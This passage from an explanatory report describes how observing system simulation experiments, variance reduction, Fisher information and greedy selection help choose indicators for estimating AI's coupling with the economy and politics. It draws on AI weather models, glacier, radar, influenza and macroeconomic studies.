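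The ocean models are poor partly because the ocean is sparsely observed. Researchers need better observations to improve the models, but they also need better models to decide which observations to collect. Zeng and colleagues recommend using several lines of evidence and running observing campaigns to study the poorly understood processes directly. Models of society have a similar problem, and it is probably more severe.

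Good models can also disagree about how useful an observation is. In 2018, the satellite readings affected by cloud and rain ranked first in the European forecasting system but had no measurable effect in the American one. These readings were real data, so a better nature run would not have removed the disagreement. Since agencies may be planning instruments for decades ahead, Zeng and colleagues suggest testing proposed instruments with the most advanced assimilation method available at any forecasting centre. Otherwise an agency could reject a useful instrument because the agency's current software can't make good use of the data.

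### Four AI weather models

Diggikar and colleagues examined this dependence on the estimation model by repeating Charney's experiment with four AI models: Microsoft's Aurora, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, NVIDIA's FourCastNet V2, and Prithvi WxC from IBM and NASA. These models learn to predict the weather from decades of past data instead of solving physical equations.

Each model started from the weather of 1 February 2023 and ran for 60 days. For the first 30 days it ran freely, until its forecast bore little relation to the real weather. Every six hours after that, the researchers overwrote one variable, such as temperature, with values from a reanalysis and left the others alone. They then measured how much the errors in the other variables fell compared with a run that received no data:

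response = 100 × (error without data − error with data) / error without data.

If the wind error is 10 metres per second without temperature data and 6 with it, the response is 40%. A negative response means correct data made the estimate worse. The table gives each model's average over all combinations of variables, along with two individual results.

| Model | Average response | Effect of wind data on temperature | Effect of temperature data on east–west wind near the equator |
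|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 52.2% | 71.3% | 31% |
| Aurora | 46.2% | 68.9% | 52% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 42.6% | 55.4% | 6% |
| GraphCast | 20.5% | 27.7% | −8.5% |

Diggikar and colleagues say that the strong results for Aurora and Prithvi WxC near the equator confirm Charney's original claim. The results show that these two models have learned a link between tropical temperature and wind. But the link may not be equally strong in the atmosphere, since the other two models responded weakly or in the wrong direction.

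The results also differed between models on whether a second type of data was worth adding. The researchers inserted temperature and wind together and compared the result with the better of the two alone. Their target was geopotential height, which is roughly the altitude at which air pressure falls to a given value. The combination did better by 11.6 percentage points in FourCastNet V2 and 4.6 in Prithvi WxC, but worse by 7.0 points in Aurora and 28.4 in GraphCast. An agency that already had wind data would reach opposite conclusions about buying temperature data depending on which model it used.

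The GraphCast experiment also showed how a fault in the estimation model can look like a fault in the data. When the researchers inserted correct temperatures at all 37 of the model's levels, the simulation became unstable. By day 60 it had produced a wind of almost 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving out the 11 highest levels stopped the instability, and the temperature data improved the east–west wind at every level the researchers saved, by 11% to 35%. GraphCast's scores for temperature data in the table come from this version. The researchers suspect that the way the model represents the poles contributed to the failure, but they have not established the cause.

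The experiment has several limits. Each result comes from a single run with one starting date, so the gap of 3.6 points between Aurora and FourCastNet V2 could be due to chance. The researchers used complete global data and overwrote the model's values, whereas a real system would have weighted sparse readings by their uncertainty. They also scored each model against the reanalysis it was trained on, which may create a version of the twin problem. Prithvi WxC's reanalysis was different from the one used for the other three models.

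One of these simplifications mattered less than expected. When the researchers added realistic, correlated errors to the temperature data for three of the models, the average effect on winds changed by at most 3.5 points at the levels they examined. They did not include GraphCast in this test.

With realistic errors, wind data improved the estimates of geopotential height more than temperature data did in all three models tested, which agrees with the 1985 finding that wind is more useful. A ranking that several models share is more credible than one from a single model, although the models could still share a mistake. The models disagreed about how temperature data affects the wind error near the equator, so an analyst using only Aurora would have expected the data to halve the error, while one using only GraphCast would have expected an increase. Checking for agreement is becoming quicker,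 since each 60-day run took between 30 minutes and two hours.

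## How do you calculate what an indicator would reveal about a coupling?

Weather OSSEs usually score an instrument by how much it improves an estimate of the atmosphere. An analyst who studies AI's effect on society wants to estimate the strength of a coupling, so she would score an indicator, such as labour's share of income, by how much a reading of it would narrow the range of coupling strengths she considers plausible. With a simple model, she can calculate this in a few lines before anyone collects the data.

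### The basic score

Call the coupling θ, and let y be the value that the model predicts for an indicator. The published figure is y plus a measurement error with variance R. If stronger couplings go with higher values of y in the model, a surprisingly high figure should raise the analyst's estimate of θ. The simplest rule changes the estimate in proportion to the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (published figure − expected figure).

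If K is too small, she wastes information, and if it is too large, she reacts to noise. The variance of her remaining error is

var(θ) − 2K cov(θ,y) + K² [var(y) + R].

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when they have no linear relationship. The expression is smallest when K = cov(θ,y) / [var(y) + R]. With that value of K, the indicator removes

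cov(θ,y)² / [var(y) + R]

from the variance of θ. Dividing by var(θ) gives the variance reduction, the fraction of the original variance that the measurement removes. The published figure itself does not appear in the formula, which is why the analyst can score an indicator in advance.

The variances and the covariance are calculated from an ensemble of runs, each with its own value of θ and its own prediction of y. Suppose four runs have couplings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and labour's share falls by 1, 3, 2 and 4 percentage points. Then var(θ) is 0.067, var(y) is 1.67 and the covariance is 0.27. If statisticians measure the fall with a typical error of 1 point, R is 1, and the measurement reduces the variance of θ by 0.27² / 2.67 = 0.027, or 40%. The typical error in θ is the square root of its variance, so it shrinks by only 23%.

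Shen, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Parameter Estimation Using Adaptive Observations Toward Maximum Total Variance Reduction*, derive the same formula from an ensemble method and write it in a more revealing form:

variance reduction = r² × var(y) / [var(y) + R],

where r is the correlation between θ and y. In the example, r² is 0.64 and the other factor is 0.625, which again gives 40%. More careful measurement can bring the second factor close to 1, but it can't change r². Even a perfect measurement of labour's share would remove only 64% of the variance in this example, because the same fall can occur with different couplings.

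### A test with simulated weather

Shen and colleagues tested the score on the Lorenz-96 equations, which meteorologists often use in place of a weather model because they take little compute to solve. The truth came from a version with 8 large-scale variables and 128 small-scale ones. The estimation model contained only the large-scale variables and replaced the influence of the small-scale ones with a quadratic formula that had three unknown coefficients. An ensemble of 30 runs represented the uncertainty.

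Once per simulated day, the researchers used noisy readings of all eight large-scale variables to correct the model's state, but only two of those readings to correct the coefficients. In one experiment, they always used the same two variables. In the other, they added up how much each reading would reduce the variance of the three coefficients, used the reading with the highest total, then recalculated the totals to choose the second reading. The chosen readings reduced the uncertainty in the coefficients faster, although the model's state ended up about equally accurate in both experiments. Good choices therefore mainly saved time, which could still matter to a government that needs to know whether a coupling is strong before the losses become hard to reverse.

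Four well-chosen readings reduced the error almost as much as all eight. The average error in the eight variables was 0.331 when the researchers left the coefficients at their initial values, 0.190 when they estimated them from two chosen readings, 0.171 with four and 0.169 with all eight. However, the ensemble became overconfident. In a reliable ensemble, the spread of the runs roughly equals the average error, but here the spread was smaller than the error and fell from 0.154 with two readings to 0.104 with eight. The error fell much less over the same range, so most of the apparent gain in certainty from the extra readings was not a gain in accuracy.

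The experiment also had no true coefficients to recover, because the small-scale variables don't follow a quadratic formula exactly. Shen and colleagues could fit reference values to the simulated truth, but they judged the method mainly by the ensemble's spread and the errors in the large-scale variables. An OSSE of society that used two different models could have the same problem, because the nature run may contain no single number matching the coupling in the estimation model.

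Small ensembles also produce correlations by chance. If 50 indicators that carried no information about the coupling were scored from 30 runs, the best-scoring one would typically appear to remove about 20% of the variance, even before any allowance for measurement error. With 1,000 runs, the figure would be about 0.6%. Weather agencies rarely have the computing time for so many runs of a global model, but a simple model of society might take only seconds to run.

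### Three invented indicators

The score can mislead an analyst who applies it to one indicator at a time. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the fall in labour's share equals a coupling multiplied by the AI industry's influence, and the analyst is unsure of each by about 10%. If the coupling is 5% higher than she expected and the influence is 10% higher, the fall is 15.5% larger, which is close to the sum of the two. She can therefore approximate the surprise in the fall as a + u, where a is the surprise in the coupling and u is the surprise in the influence. Measured in units of 10%, each has a variance of 1, and she assumes they are independent.

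Her target is a. The industry's influence is a nuisance parameter: she has no interest in it for its own sake, but it affects the data. She can choose between three indicators with independent errors:

- Labour's share measures a + u with an error variance of 0.25.
- Reliance on AI for information is further downstream and measures a + u with an error variance of 1.
- Lobbying spend measures only u, with an error variance of 0.25.

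For labour's share, the covariance with a is 1 and var(y) is 2, so the variance reduction is 1 / 2.25, or 44.4%. The reduction is 1 / 3 for reliance on AI and zero for lobbying spend, which does not depend on the coupling.

The results change when indicators are combined. Lobbying data would reduce the variance of u from 1 to 0.2, so adding it to labour's share would remove 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.25), or 69.0%, of the coupling's variance. Adding reliance on AI instead would only give a second measurement of the sum that labour's share measures. The combined error variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.2, and the two indicators would remove 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.2), or 45.5%, of the coupling's variance.

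| Indicators | Coupling variance removed |
|---|---|
| Labour's share | 44.4% |
| Reliance on AI | 33.3% |
| Lobbying spend | 0% |
| Labour's share and reliance on AI | 45.5% |
| Reliance on AI and lobbying spend | 45.5% |
| Labour's share and lobbying spend | 69.0% |
| All three | 71.4% |

Someone who already has data on labour's share, as most governments do, would gain 24.5 percentage points from adding lobbying data and 1 point from adding data on reliance. Lobbying data is therefore the best second indicator to add, even though it scores zero on its own.

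A large fall in labour's share could mean that the coupling is stronger than expected or that the industry has more influence than expected. Suppose the fall is 2 units larger than expected. From this alone, the analyst would raise her estimate of the coupling by 0.89 units. If lobbying spend were also 2 units higher than expected, she would attribute most of the fall to the industry's influence and raise her estimate by only 0.28 units. If lobbying spend were no higher than expected, she would raise it by 1.38 units.

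Real indicators might not rank this way. Replacing the product with a sum is accurate only for small departures from what was expected. If the coupling and the influence were both 50% higher than expected, the fall would be 125% larger, but the sum would give 100%. A disagreement over whether a coupling is 0.3 or 0.9 is far too large for the sum to be accurate.

### Identifiability and Fisher information

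Measuring labour's share more carefully or for longer does little to resolve its ambiguity if the industry's influence stays at the same unknown level. Ten years of readings with independent errors would reduce the error variance from 0.25 to 0.025, but raise the variance reduction only from 44.4% to 49.4%. The reduction can never exceed 50%, because even unlimited data would determine only the sum of a and u. Statisticians therefore say that a is not identifiable from these data.

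The result depends on how the nuisance parameter, the industry's influence, changes over time. If it varied independently from year to year while the coupling stayed fixed, the variations would largely average out, and ten years of data would remove 88.9% of the variance. Real influence probably changes slowly, so the reduction would fall between that figure and the one for constant influence.

Fisher information is a standard check for this problem. It measures how strongly the expected data respond to small changes in the parameters, relative to the measurement error. For a single parameter and normally distributed errors, it is the squared response divided by R. Labour's share changes by one unit for each unit of a, so its Fisher information about a is 1 / 0.25 = 4 if u is already known. The inverse, 0.25, is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate of a from this reading could have,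 a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound.

With two unknowns, the Fisher information becomes a table of four numbers. Its rows and columns stand for a and u:

| | a | u |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 |
| u | 4 | 4 |

The determinant, 4 × 4 − 4 × 4, is zero, so the table has no inverse and there is no finite bound for a. Reliance on AI would change every entry from 4 to 5, and the determinant would still be zero. Lobbying spend would add 4 to the bottom-right entry only, making the determinant 16 and the bound for a 8 / 16 = 0.5. Subtracting the lobbying figure from the labour figure gives the same result, because it leaves a plus two errors, each with a variance of 0.25. The remaining variance in the earlier calculation was lower, at 0.31, because it also used what the analyst knew beforehand.

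The timing of measurements can matter as much as the choice of indicator. *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise* (Qi and Baker, 2025) studied a population that grows quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling, as the adoption of a technology often does. Its growth curve has three unknowns: the growth rate, the ceiling and the starting size. Early readings contain little information about the ceiling, however accurate they are. The best measurement times also changed when errors in neighbouring readings were correlated. Official statistics often have such errors, for instance when a survey uses the same flawed sample for several years.

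Qi and Baker point out that Fisher information describes the model only near one assumed set of parameter values, so a design based on it can be inefficient if those values are far from the truth. They therefore also use Sobol' indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output each parameter causes when the parameters vary over their whole plausible range. Starting from a single guess seems particularly risky for couplings, because people dispute their size and even their sign.

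### What an identical twin would conclude

An identical twin experiment could completely hide the value of lobbying data. Suppose the nature run and the estimation model contain the same fixed value for the industry's influence, u. The analyst then treats u as known, and only the coupling is uncertain. Labour's share removes 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the coupling's variance, and reliance on AI removes 50%. Lobbying spend removes nothing, alone or in combination with other indicators, because it measures u, which the model already has exactly right. The analyst would choose labour's share and reliance on AI, expecting to remove 83.3% of the variance.

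The OSSE would confirm her expectation, because the influence in the simulated truth is exactly what she assumed. But suppose that in reality u varies with a variance of 1. Using labour's share alone, she multiplies each surprise by 0.8, as her model recommends, and the expected squared error of her estimate is

0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.84.

The terms come from the coupling, the industry's influence and the measurement error. The expected squared error was 1 before she had any data. She believes she has removed 80% of it, but she has actually removed 16%.

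Adding reliance on AI as an indicator would make this worse. Under her model, she would react even more strongly to each surprise, and the true reduction would fall from 16% to 13.9%. Using reliance on AI alone would do better than either, with a reduction of 25%, because its larger error would make her more cautious. If the variance of the industry's influence were above 1.25, using labour's share in this way would leave her with a worse estimate than ignoring the data.

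*Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) calls this negative interference. It uses an equation of the same form, in which an outcome depends on a target plus a nuisance parameter. If the nuisance parameter is larger than the analyst assumed, she attributes the excess to the target, whatever the target's true value. The paper's simulations indicate that this happens often in practice.

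The remedy is to learn about the nuisance parameter too, but then the analyst must decide how to divide a limited budget. In the invented example the choice is easy, because lobbying data are the best purchase for anyone who admits that the industry's influence is uncertain. With more unknowns, she could spend most of her money on nuisance parameters and have little left for measuring the coupling's effects. But Sloman and colleagues show that she can't safely ignore them, because some errors about them are so severe that no finite amount of data would correct the estimate.

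### Expected information gain

Variance reduction can also miss a useful indicator when the indicator's relationship with the coupling is far from linear. Suppose parliaments pass more emergency laws whenever the coupling between economy and politics is strong, whether it reinforces people's losses or counteracts them. Positive and negative couplings then cancel out in the covariance, so a count of emergency laws scores zero, even though it would help estimate the coupling's strength, if not its direction.

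Expected information gain avoids this problem. It is the average fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit. To calculate it, the analyst draws a coupling from her ensemble and simulates a reading. She then compares how probable that reading is under the chosen coupling with how probable it is on average over all the couplings she considers plausible. The expected information gain is the average of

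log₂ [p(reading | coupling) / p(reading)]

over many such draws. If the indicator is unrelated to the coupling, the two probabilities are always equal and the gain is zero.

For linear relationships and normal distributions, the formula reduces to ½ log₂ (old variance / new variance). In the invented example, labour's share provides 0.42 bits about the coupling, reliance on AI provides 0.29 bits and lobbying spend provides none. Labour's share and reliance on AI together provide only 0.44 bits, compared with 0.71 if their separate scores are added, because they are largely redundant. Labour's share and lobbying spend together provide 0.84 bits, twice the sum of their separate scores, because they are complementary.

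Analysts can therefore go wrong if they score every reading as if it were the first. This shortcut makes large problems much easier to compute, but *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (de Montella and Sager, 2026) shows that it can count the same information twice. The paper's alternative keeps an approximate record of what earlier readings would have revealed and uses it to estimate how much each new reading would add. The approximation is exact for linear relationships with normal distributions. The method also produces a plan that is fixed in advance, which would suit statistical agencies that have to commit to a survey years ahead. It works best with few unknown parameters, so a model with dozens of couplings would need further simplification.

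The calculation is also difficult for society because nobody directly observes quantities such as political influence. The probability of a reading then depends on both the coupling and the whole hidden history behind the reading, so the analyst has to average over all possible histories. *Online Bayesian Experimental Design for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Pérez-Vieites, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The method keeps a large set of candidate parameter values and, for each one, a set of candidate hidden states. When new data arrive, it gives more weight to the candidates that predicted them well, then calculates which measurement would be most informative next.

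Earlier methods often reprocessed the entire history at each step, so their total computation grew with the square of the number of steps. The new method moves each candidate forward by one step, so its total computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Pérez-Vieites and colleagues tested it on tracking a moving source and on a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. An epidemic resembles the social problem in one way: officials see reported cases, not the true number of infections. But the method assumes the model's structure is known, and that structure is much better established for epidemics than for AI's effects on politics.

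A full analysis can also take too long when each run is slow. Shin, Kale and Howland (2026), in *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification*, trained fast statistical imitations of a weather model on several hundred runs, instead of the roughly 100,000 a full analysis would need. They then looked for readings where the parameter's effect exceeded the noise and its own effect exceeded its interactions with other parameters. These readings gave accurate estimates in tests with synthetic data, but the same model generated the data and the estimates, so the tests did not cover errors in the model's structure.

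The two conditions work if the analyst applies them to every uncertain parameter, as Shin and colleagues did for turbulence. In the invented example, an analyst who applied them only to the coupling would discard lobbying spend, because the coupling does not affect it.

### Choosing indicators one by one

With 50 candidate indicators and a budget for 5, there are about 2.1 million possible sets. A computer can score them all with the linear formula, but not if each score requires many runs of a slow model. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which picks the best indicator, rescores the rest given those already picked, and repeats.

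Greedy selection has a guaranteed minimum performance when returns diminish (submodularity), meaning that an indicator never adds more information to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that greedy selection then provides at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a larger share in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

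Indicators differ in price (a survey costs far more than a search through lobbying records), so the analyst can choose them by information per dollar. To keep the 63% guarantee, Krause and Guestrin run the procedure from every set of three indicators that fits the budget and take the best result. A simpler version needs much less computing but halves the guarantee.

The guarantee for information gain requires the readings to be independent once the target is known. This holds if the target includes all the unknowns and the measurement errors are independent. *On submodularity of the expected information gain* (2025) covers this case for linear models with normal distributions. In the invented example, labour's share and lobbying spend are independent once both a and u are known, because only their separate measurement errors remain.

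The condition fails when the coupling is the only target. For someone who knows a but not u, the remaining variation in the two indicators comes mostly from the industry's influence and has a correlation of 0.8. This has the same effect as a shared measurement error. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) gives a three-sensor example in which one sensor becomes more valuable after another is switched on, if their errors are correlated strongly enough. *Sensor Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Trees with Nuisances*, by Levine and How, makes the general point that nuisance parameters can remove the independence the guarantee depends on.

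Krause and Guestrin illustrate the failure by asking whether two fair coins landed on the same side. Seeing both coins settles the question, although seeing only one gives no information about the answer. *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) describes a related effect that social scientists know from regression, in which controlling for a "suppressor variable" makes another variable look more important. Lobbying spend is a suppressor variable in the invented example.

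Greedy selection still finds the best pair there. It chooses labour's share first, and when the analyst recalculates the scores, lobbying spend scores far higher than reliance on AI. Someone who picked the top two indicators from a ranking of individual scores would get the wrong pair, so publishing such a ranking would encourage this mistake.

A small change to the example makes greedy selection fail as well. Suppose the industry's influence has a variance of 9 instead of 1, and the analyst can replace reliance on AI with an expert survey that measures the coupling directly but with an error variance of 9. Alone, the survey removes 10.0% of the coupling's variance, labour's share removes 9.8% and lobbying spend removes none. Greedy selection picks the survey and then labour's share, which together remove 18.0%, whereas labour's share and lobbying spend together would have removed 67.0%.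 *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) gives a more extreme case with three variables, in which the best pair predicts the target perfectly and the greedy pair explains almost none of its variation.

*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) measures this risk with the submodularity ratio, γ, which compares what several variables add separately with what they add together, in the worst case. If γ is at least 1, returns diminish and the full guarantee applies. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible variance reduction. In the original example, γ is about 0.64, which lowers the guarantee from 63% to 47%. With the more uncertain influence and the expert survey, γ is about 0.14 and the guarantee is only 13%. In the paper's experiments on real data, greedy methods often performed well even when the variables were highly correlated, so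 a weak guarantee doesn't mean the result will be poor.

The analyst can reduce the risk by starting with every candidate and repeatedly dropping the one whose removal matters least. In both examples this leaves labour's share and lobbying spend, because she judges each indicator while its partner is still in the set. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) discusses this approach, along with guarantees for cases where returns don't diminish. For a short list of candidates, scoring every pair is simpler.

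The analyst can also widen the target by scoring indicators on what they reveal about the coupling and the industry's influence together. Returns then diminish again, and the 63% guarantee holds again, but for the wider target. In the example with the expert survey, greedy selection would then choose labour's share and lobbying spend. Levine and How use such a wider target to calculate how far a selection could be from the best one.

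They also warn that a selector with the wider target can keep choosing indicators that mainly provide information about nuisance parameters. Suppose the analyst in the original example could afford only one indicator and labour's share was not available. Lobbying spend provides 1.16 bits about the two unknowns together and reliance on AI provides 0.79, so she would buy lobbying data. She would learn a good deal about the industry's influence but nothing about the coupling.

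## Where has this been done for parameters, or for human systems?

Researchers have run OSSEs to estimate hidden parameters of glaciers and storms, and have tested disease surveillance and economic data in similar ways. None of these studies covers the links between the economy, politics and culture, but they give some idea of what happens when the target can't be observed directly or the system includes people.

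### A glacier's hidden bed

Satellites can measure the height and speed of a glacier's surface. But how fast the glacier will lose ice also depends on the friction underneath it and the shape of its bed. Researchers usually can't measure the friction, and radar surveys measure the bed only along separate tracks. Choi, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of the state and parameters in ice sheet model*, tested how well they could estimate the friction and the bed's shape from surface data. They believe their study is the first to use OSSEs for ice sheets.

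Their nature run was an invented glacier, 640 kilometres long and 80 wide, with friction similar to that of Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica. It retreated slowly for about 130 simulated years, then lost ice faster when the line where the glacier starts to float reached bed that slopes down towards the interior. The researchers gave an ensemble of 50 runs yearly readings of the surface's height, with typical errors of 5 metres, and of its speed, with typical errors of 10 metres per year. They then used the ensemble's average estimate to forecast the ice loss up to year 200.

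| Years of data | Error in forecast ice loss at year 200 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 3,800 |
| 15 | 350 |
| 30 | 90 |

The central forecast was about 40% worse with five years of data than with none. The friction estimate improved rapidly in the first three years and the forecast was accurate until year 15, so an early check would not have revealed the problem. Errors in the initial guesses may have partly cancelled out, and the first few years of data may have corrected only some of them. The result comes from a single invented glacier, so we can't tell how often short records make forecasts worse.

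Longer records made the central forecast more accurate and narrowed the ensemble's spread. Without data, the runs predicted losses of between 7,300 and 29,600 billion tonnes, and only about a quarter of them predicted when the loss would accelerate. Fifteen years of data narrowed this spread by about 86%. Another 15 years barely narrowed it further, although the error in the central forecast kept falling.

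A government that started a survey of AI's effects in 2026 might still have a misleadingly short record in 2031, when it has to decide whether to renew the funding. An OSSE could reveal this danger in advance if the analyst scores the forecasts at several record lengths, not only at the end.

Choi and colleagues also varied the height data, imitating NASA's ICESat-2 satellite, which measures height along tracks. Tracks 5 kilometres apart worked about as well as complete coverage. Widening the gaps to 10 or 15 kilometres raised the errors in the estimates by up to 16%. With a grid of one height reading every 20 kilometres, the estimates started to get worse after 20 years of data.

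The precision of the height readings mattered more for estimating the bed's shape than for estimating friction. Changing their typical error from 5 to 20 metres altered the error in the bed's shape by about 10%, but the error in friction by only about 3%. More accurate speed readings did improve the friction estimate. Someone who wanted to know the friction would therefore gain little by paying for a more precise height sensor.

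These were identical twin experiments, and the estimation model had the correct values for everything except the friction, the bed and the ice thickness. Choi and colleagues warn that in a real glacier, a wrong value for the ice's viscosity could distort the friction estimate. The AI industry's influence caused the same problem in the invented example of labour's share.

### Rain, snow and hail

Jung, Xue and Zhang (2010), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Microphysical Parameters and the Atmospheric State*, tested which radar measurements could identify five parameters in a simulated thunderstorm. Two were the densities of snow and hail. The other three, for rain, snow and hail, help determine how many particles there are of each size. All five also appear in the observation operator, because the strength of a radar echo depends on what the beam hits. A wrong parameter therefore distorts both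 the simulated storm and how the readings are interpreted.

The basic measurement is reflectivity, the strength of the returning echo. When only one parameter was wrong, reflectivity gave good average estimates of four of the five, but its estimate of the hail-number parameter averaged about ten times the true value. A second measurement, differential reflectivity, compares the echoes from horizontally and vertically polarised waves. Used alone, it lowered the hail-number estimate to about twice the true value, but it did worse than reflectivity on the other four parameters.

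Differential reflectivity was better for hail even though it can respond far less to the hail parameter. At one point near the storm's core, moving that parameter across its plausible range changed reflectivity by 29 decibels, about 15 times the typical measurement error. It changed differential reflectivity by only 0.2 decibels, about the same as the typical error. But extra snow and extra hail both strengthen the echo, so they are hard to tell apart using reflectivity. A wrong hail parameter also caused larger mistakes in interpreting reflectivity.

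The researchers then set all five parameters to wrong values at once. Estimating them from reflectivity alone left the snow parameters further from the truth than the initial guesses, with the hail-number parameter off by about 2,200%. When they left the two snow parameters at their wrong values and estimated only the other three, the hail error fell to about 180%. Adding a third measurement, which records how far the two polarised signals drift out of step, reduced it to 17%. Part of this improvement may be due to easier starting guesses, because the hail parameter began ten times too high in all the three-parameter runs but a hundred times too high in half of the five-parameter runs.

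The value of the third measurement depended heavily on which parameters the researchers estimated. It reduced errors in the storm's winds, temperatures and water content by an average of 11% when they estimated all five parameters, and by 53% when they estimated three. An analyst's score for a social indicator could vary similarly, depending on which unknowns the analyst estimates.

The radar readings barely respond to the snow parameters, so trying to correct those parameters mostly added errors. The earlier warning against ignoring nuisance parameters still applies to the invented example. There, labour's share depends as much on the industry's influence as on the coupling, so ignoring that influence causes serious errors.

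The location of the readings can matter too. *Kalman filter data assimilation* (Bellsky, Kostelich and Mahalov, 2014) used a 40-variable version of the Lorenz-96 equations to compare taking readings where the ensemble's runs disagreed most with taking them at random places, while also estimating one unknown parameter. After 100 rounds with two readings each, the targeted readings had removed 53% of the error in the model's variables and the random ones 38%. Targeting helped less with eight readings per round, when the figures were 95% and 92%.

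This rule depends on how uncertain a variable is, but not on whether it is related to the parameter. In this model the parameter directly affects every variable, so the omission did little harm. In a model of society, the same omission could lead an analyst to choose a very uncertain indicator unrelated to the coupling. Bellsky and colleagues also note that targeted observations of real weather have often improved forecasts but occasionally made them worse.

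### Choosing where to monitor influenza

Some of the best examples involving people come from disease surveillance. *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation* (Pei, Teng and colleagues, 2021) selects which of 35 US states to monitor for influenza. In its model, people catch the virus, recover and gradually lose their immunity. Commuters carry the virus between states, so data from one state can improve the estimate for another.

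The researchers used the variance-reduction formula to calculate how much each state's data would reduce uncertainty about infections in every other state. They also calculated how fast the remaining uncertainty would grow as the epidemic spread. They then used a computer to search for the set of states whose data would best limit this growth.

They tested the networks on real data from nine influenza seasons, 2008–2009 to 2016–2017. The data came from the US military's health surveillance branch and combined the rate of influenza-like illness with the results of laboratory tests. They gave the model data from only the selected states and had it forecast influenza in all 35. This was an OSE rather than an OSSE, because they withheld real data.

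In most cases, the chosen networks gave significantly better forecasts for the following week than networks of the states with the most people or the most commuters. Each extra state helped less than the one before. With enough states monitored, forecasts for unmonitored states became about as accurate as those for monitored ones. But the researchers appear to have used the same nine seasons to choose the networks and to test them, which would favour their method.

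Greedy selection had no performance guarantee here, because the researchers' measure of uncertainty did not always show diminishing returns. It still did as well as the slower search on networks of fewer than 15 states.

A much simpler rule, which selects states whose population is large compared with the average of their neighbours, also came close to the full calculation. Washington ranks 11th of the 35 states by population and 25th by number of commuters, but it ranks third on this measure, and the full calculation also gave it high priority.

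Pei and colleagues studied why the rule works by simulating 20 outbreaks across 3,108 US counties. Choosing the most populous counties clustered monitoring sites around a few large cities, where they collected overlapping information. Choosing at random avoided most of the clustering but included many small counties with noisy data. The rule avoided both problems by mostly picking one centre in each region. Once it had selected 10% of the counties, adding more barely reduced the forecast error.

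The researchers then tried the rule on real data for two other viruses, human metapneumovirus and a seasonal coronavirus, over four seasons. It again tended to give better forecasts than the other simple rules. This is a stronger test than the one on influenza, because they had found the rule using influenza data.

A rule of thumb, such as choosing the most informative indicator in each part of society before adding a second one in any part, might also be useful for social indicators. But Pei and colleagues could trust their rule only because they had compared it with a full calculation and with real epidemics.

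### Simulated outbreaks in Boston

*In silico Surveillance* (Lewis, Eubank and colleagues, 2013) tested how well surveillance systems would detect local outbreaks. It used an agent-based model, which simulates each person separately, to create a synthetic population of the Boston area with homes, daily activities and contacts, and then simulated 100 years of influenza-like illness.

The model also simulated how illnesses get into the records. Only some of the people who fell ill sought care. Among those who did, people whose symptoms began on a Monday had a 37% chance of going that same day, compared with 25% for people whose symptoms began on a Saturday. Simulations of social indicators need to model behaviour too, because people decide whether to answer a survey and companies decide how to classify their spending.

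The researchers compared six systems covering about 6%, 12% or 18% of the population. In three of them, the people covered were spread across zip codes in the same way as the members of a real health insurer, Harvard Pilgrim Health Care. The other three covered the same proportion of residents in each of those zip codes. The researchers inserted 12 small artificial outbreaks into each simulated year and checked whether standard software detected them.

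The proportion detected ranged from 21% to 95%. Systems with the insurer's real geographical distribution generally did better than those with evenly spread coverage. Covering more people made detection more likely but not significantly earlier, and in the evenly spread systems the highest coverage led to later detection. Lewis and colleagues conclude that geographical distribution can matter more than the number of people covered.

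False alarms were much more common than expected. At the strictest threshold, the software should have produced about 36.5 in 100 years. The smallest system based on the insurer's members produced 244, and the other five produced between 394 and 732. The software assumes that ordinary cases occur in proportion to population, but the simulated illness occurred in clusters. If social indicators also move together for ordinary reasons, such as a recession, an early-warning system for disempowerment could have the same problem.

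The simulated case counts had seasonal and weekly patterns like those in real data, but the detection rates come entirely from the simulation. Running the model and the detection software took 84,000 hours of computing.

### Economic data that reveal parameters

Economists have come closer to ranking indicators by what they reveal about parameters. *Choosing the Variables to Estimate Singular DSGE Models* (Canova, Ferroni and Matthes, 2014) proposed two methods for choosing data for a type of macroeconomic model that central banks use. It applied them to a model with seven measurable series: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate. The model had only four sources of random shocks, which limited the standard estimation method to four series at a time. Of the 35 possible sets of four, Canova and colleagues recommended output, consumption and investment,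 plus either wages or hours.

Iskrev and Ritto (2016), in *Choosing the variables to estimate singular DSGE models*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same model. They used Fisher information, which an analyst can calculate before collecting any data. All 35 sets of variables passed the test for identifiability, so that test could not distinguish between them, but they differed greatly in how precisely they could determine the parameters.

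Iskrev and Ritto calculated the Cramér–Rao bound, or minimum variance, for each parameter, given 150 periods of data. They then averaged these bounds over six parameters that Canova and colleagues had emphasised. The best set was consumption, investment, inflation and the interest rate, with an average of 0.120. The recommended set with wages averaged 0.256, and the one with hours averaged 0.834, the worst of all 35 sets. Both recommended sets leave out inflation and the interest rate, so they contain little information about how the central bank sets interest rates.

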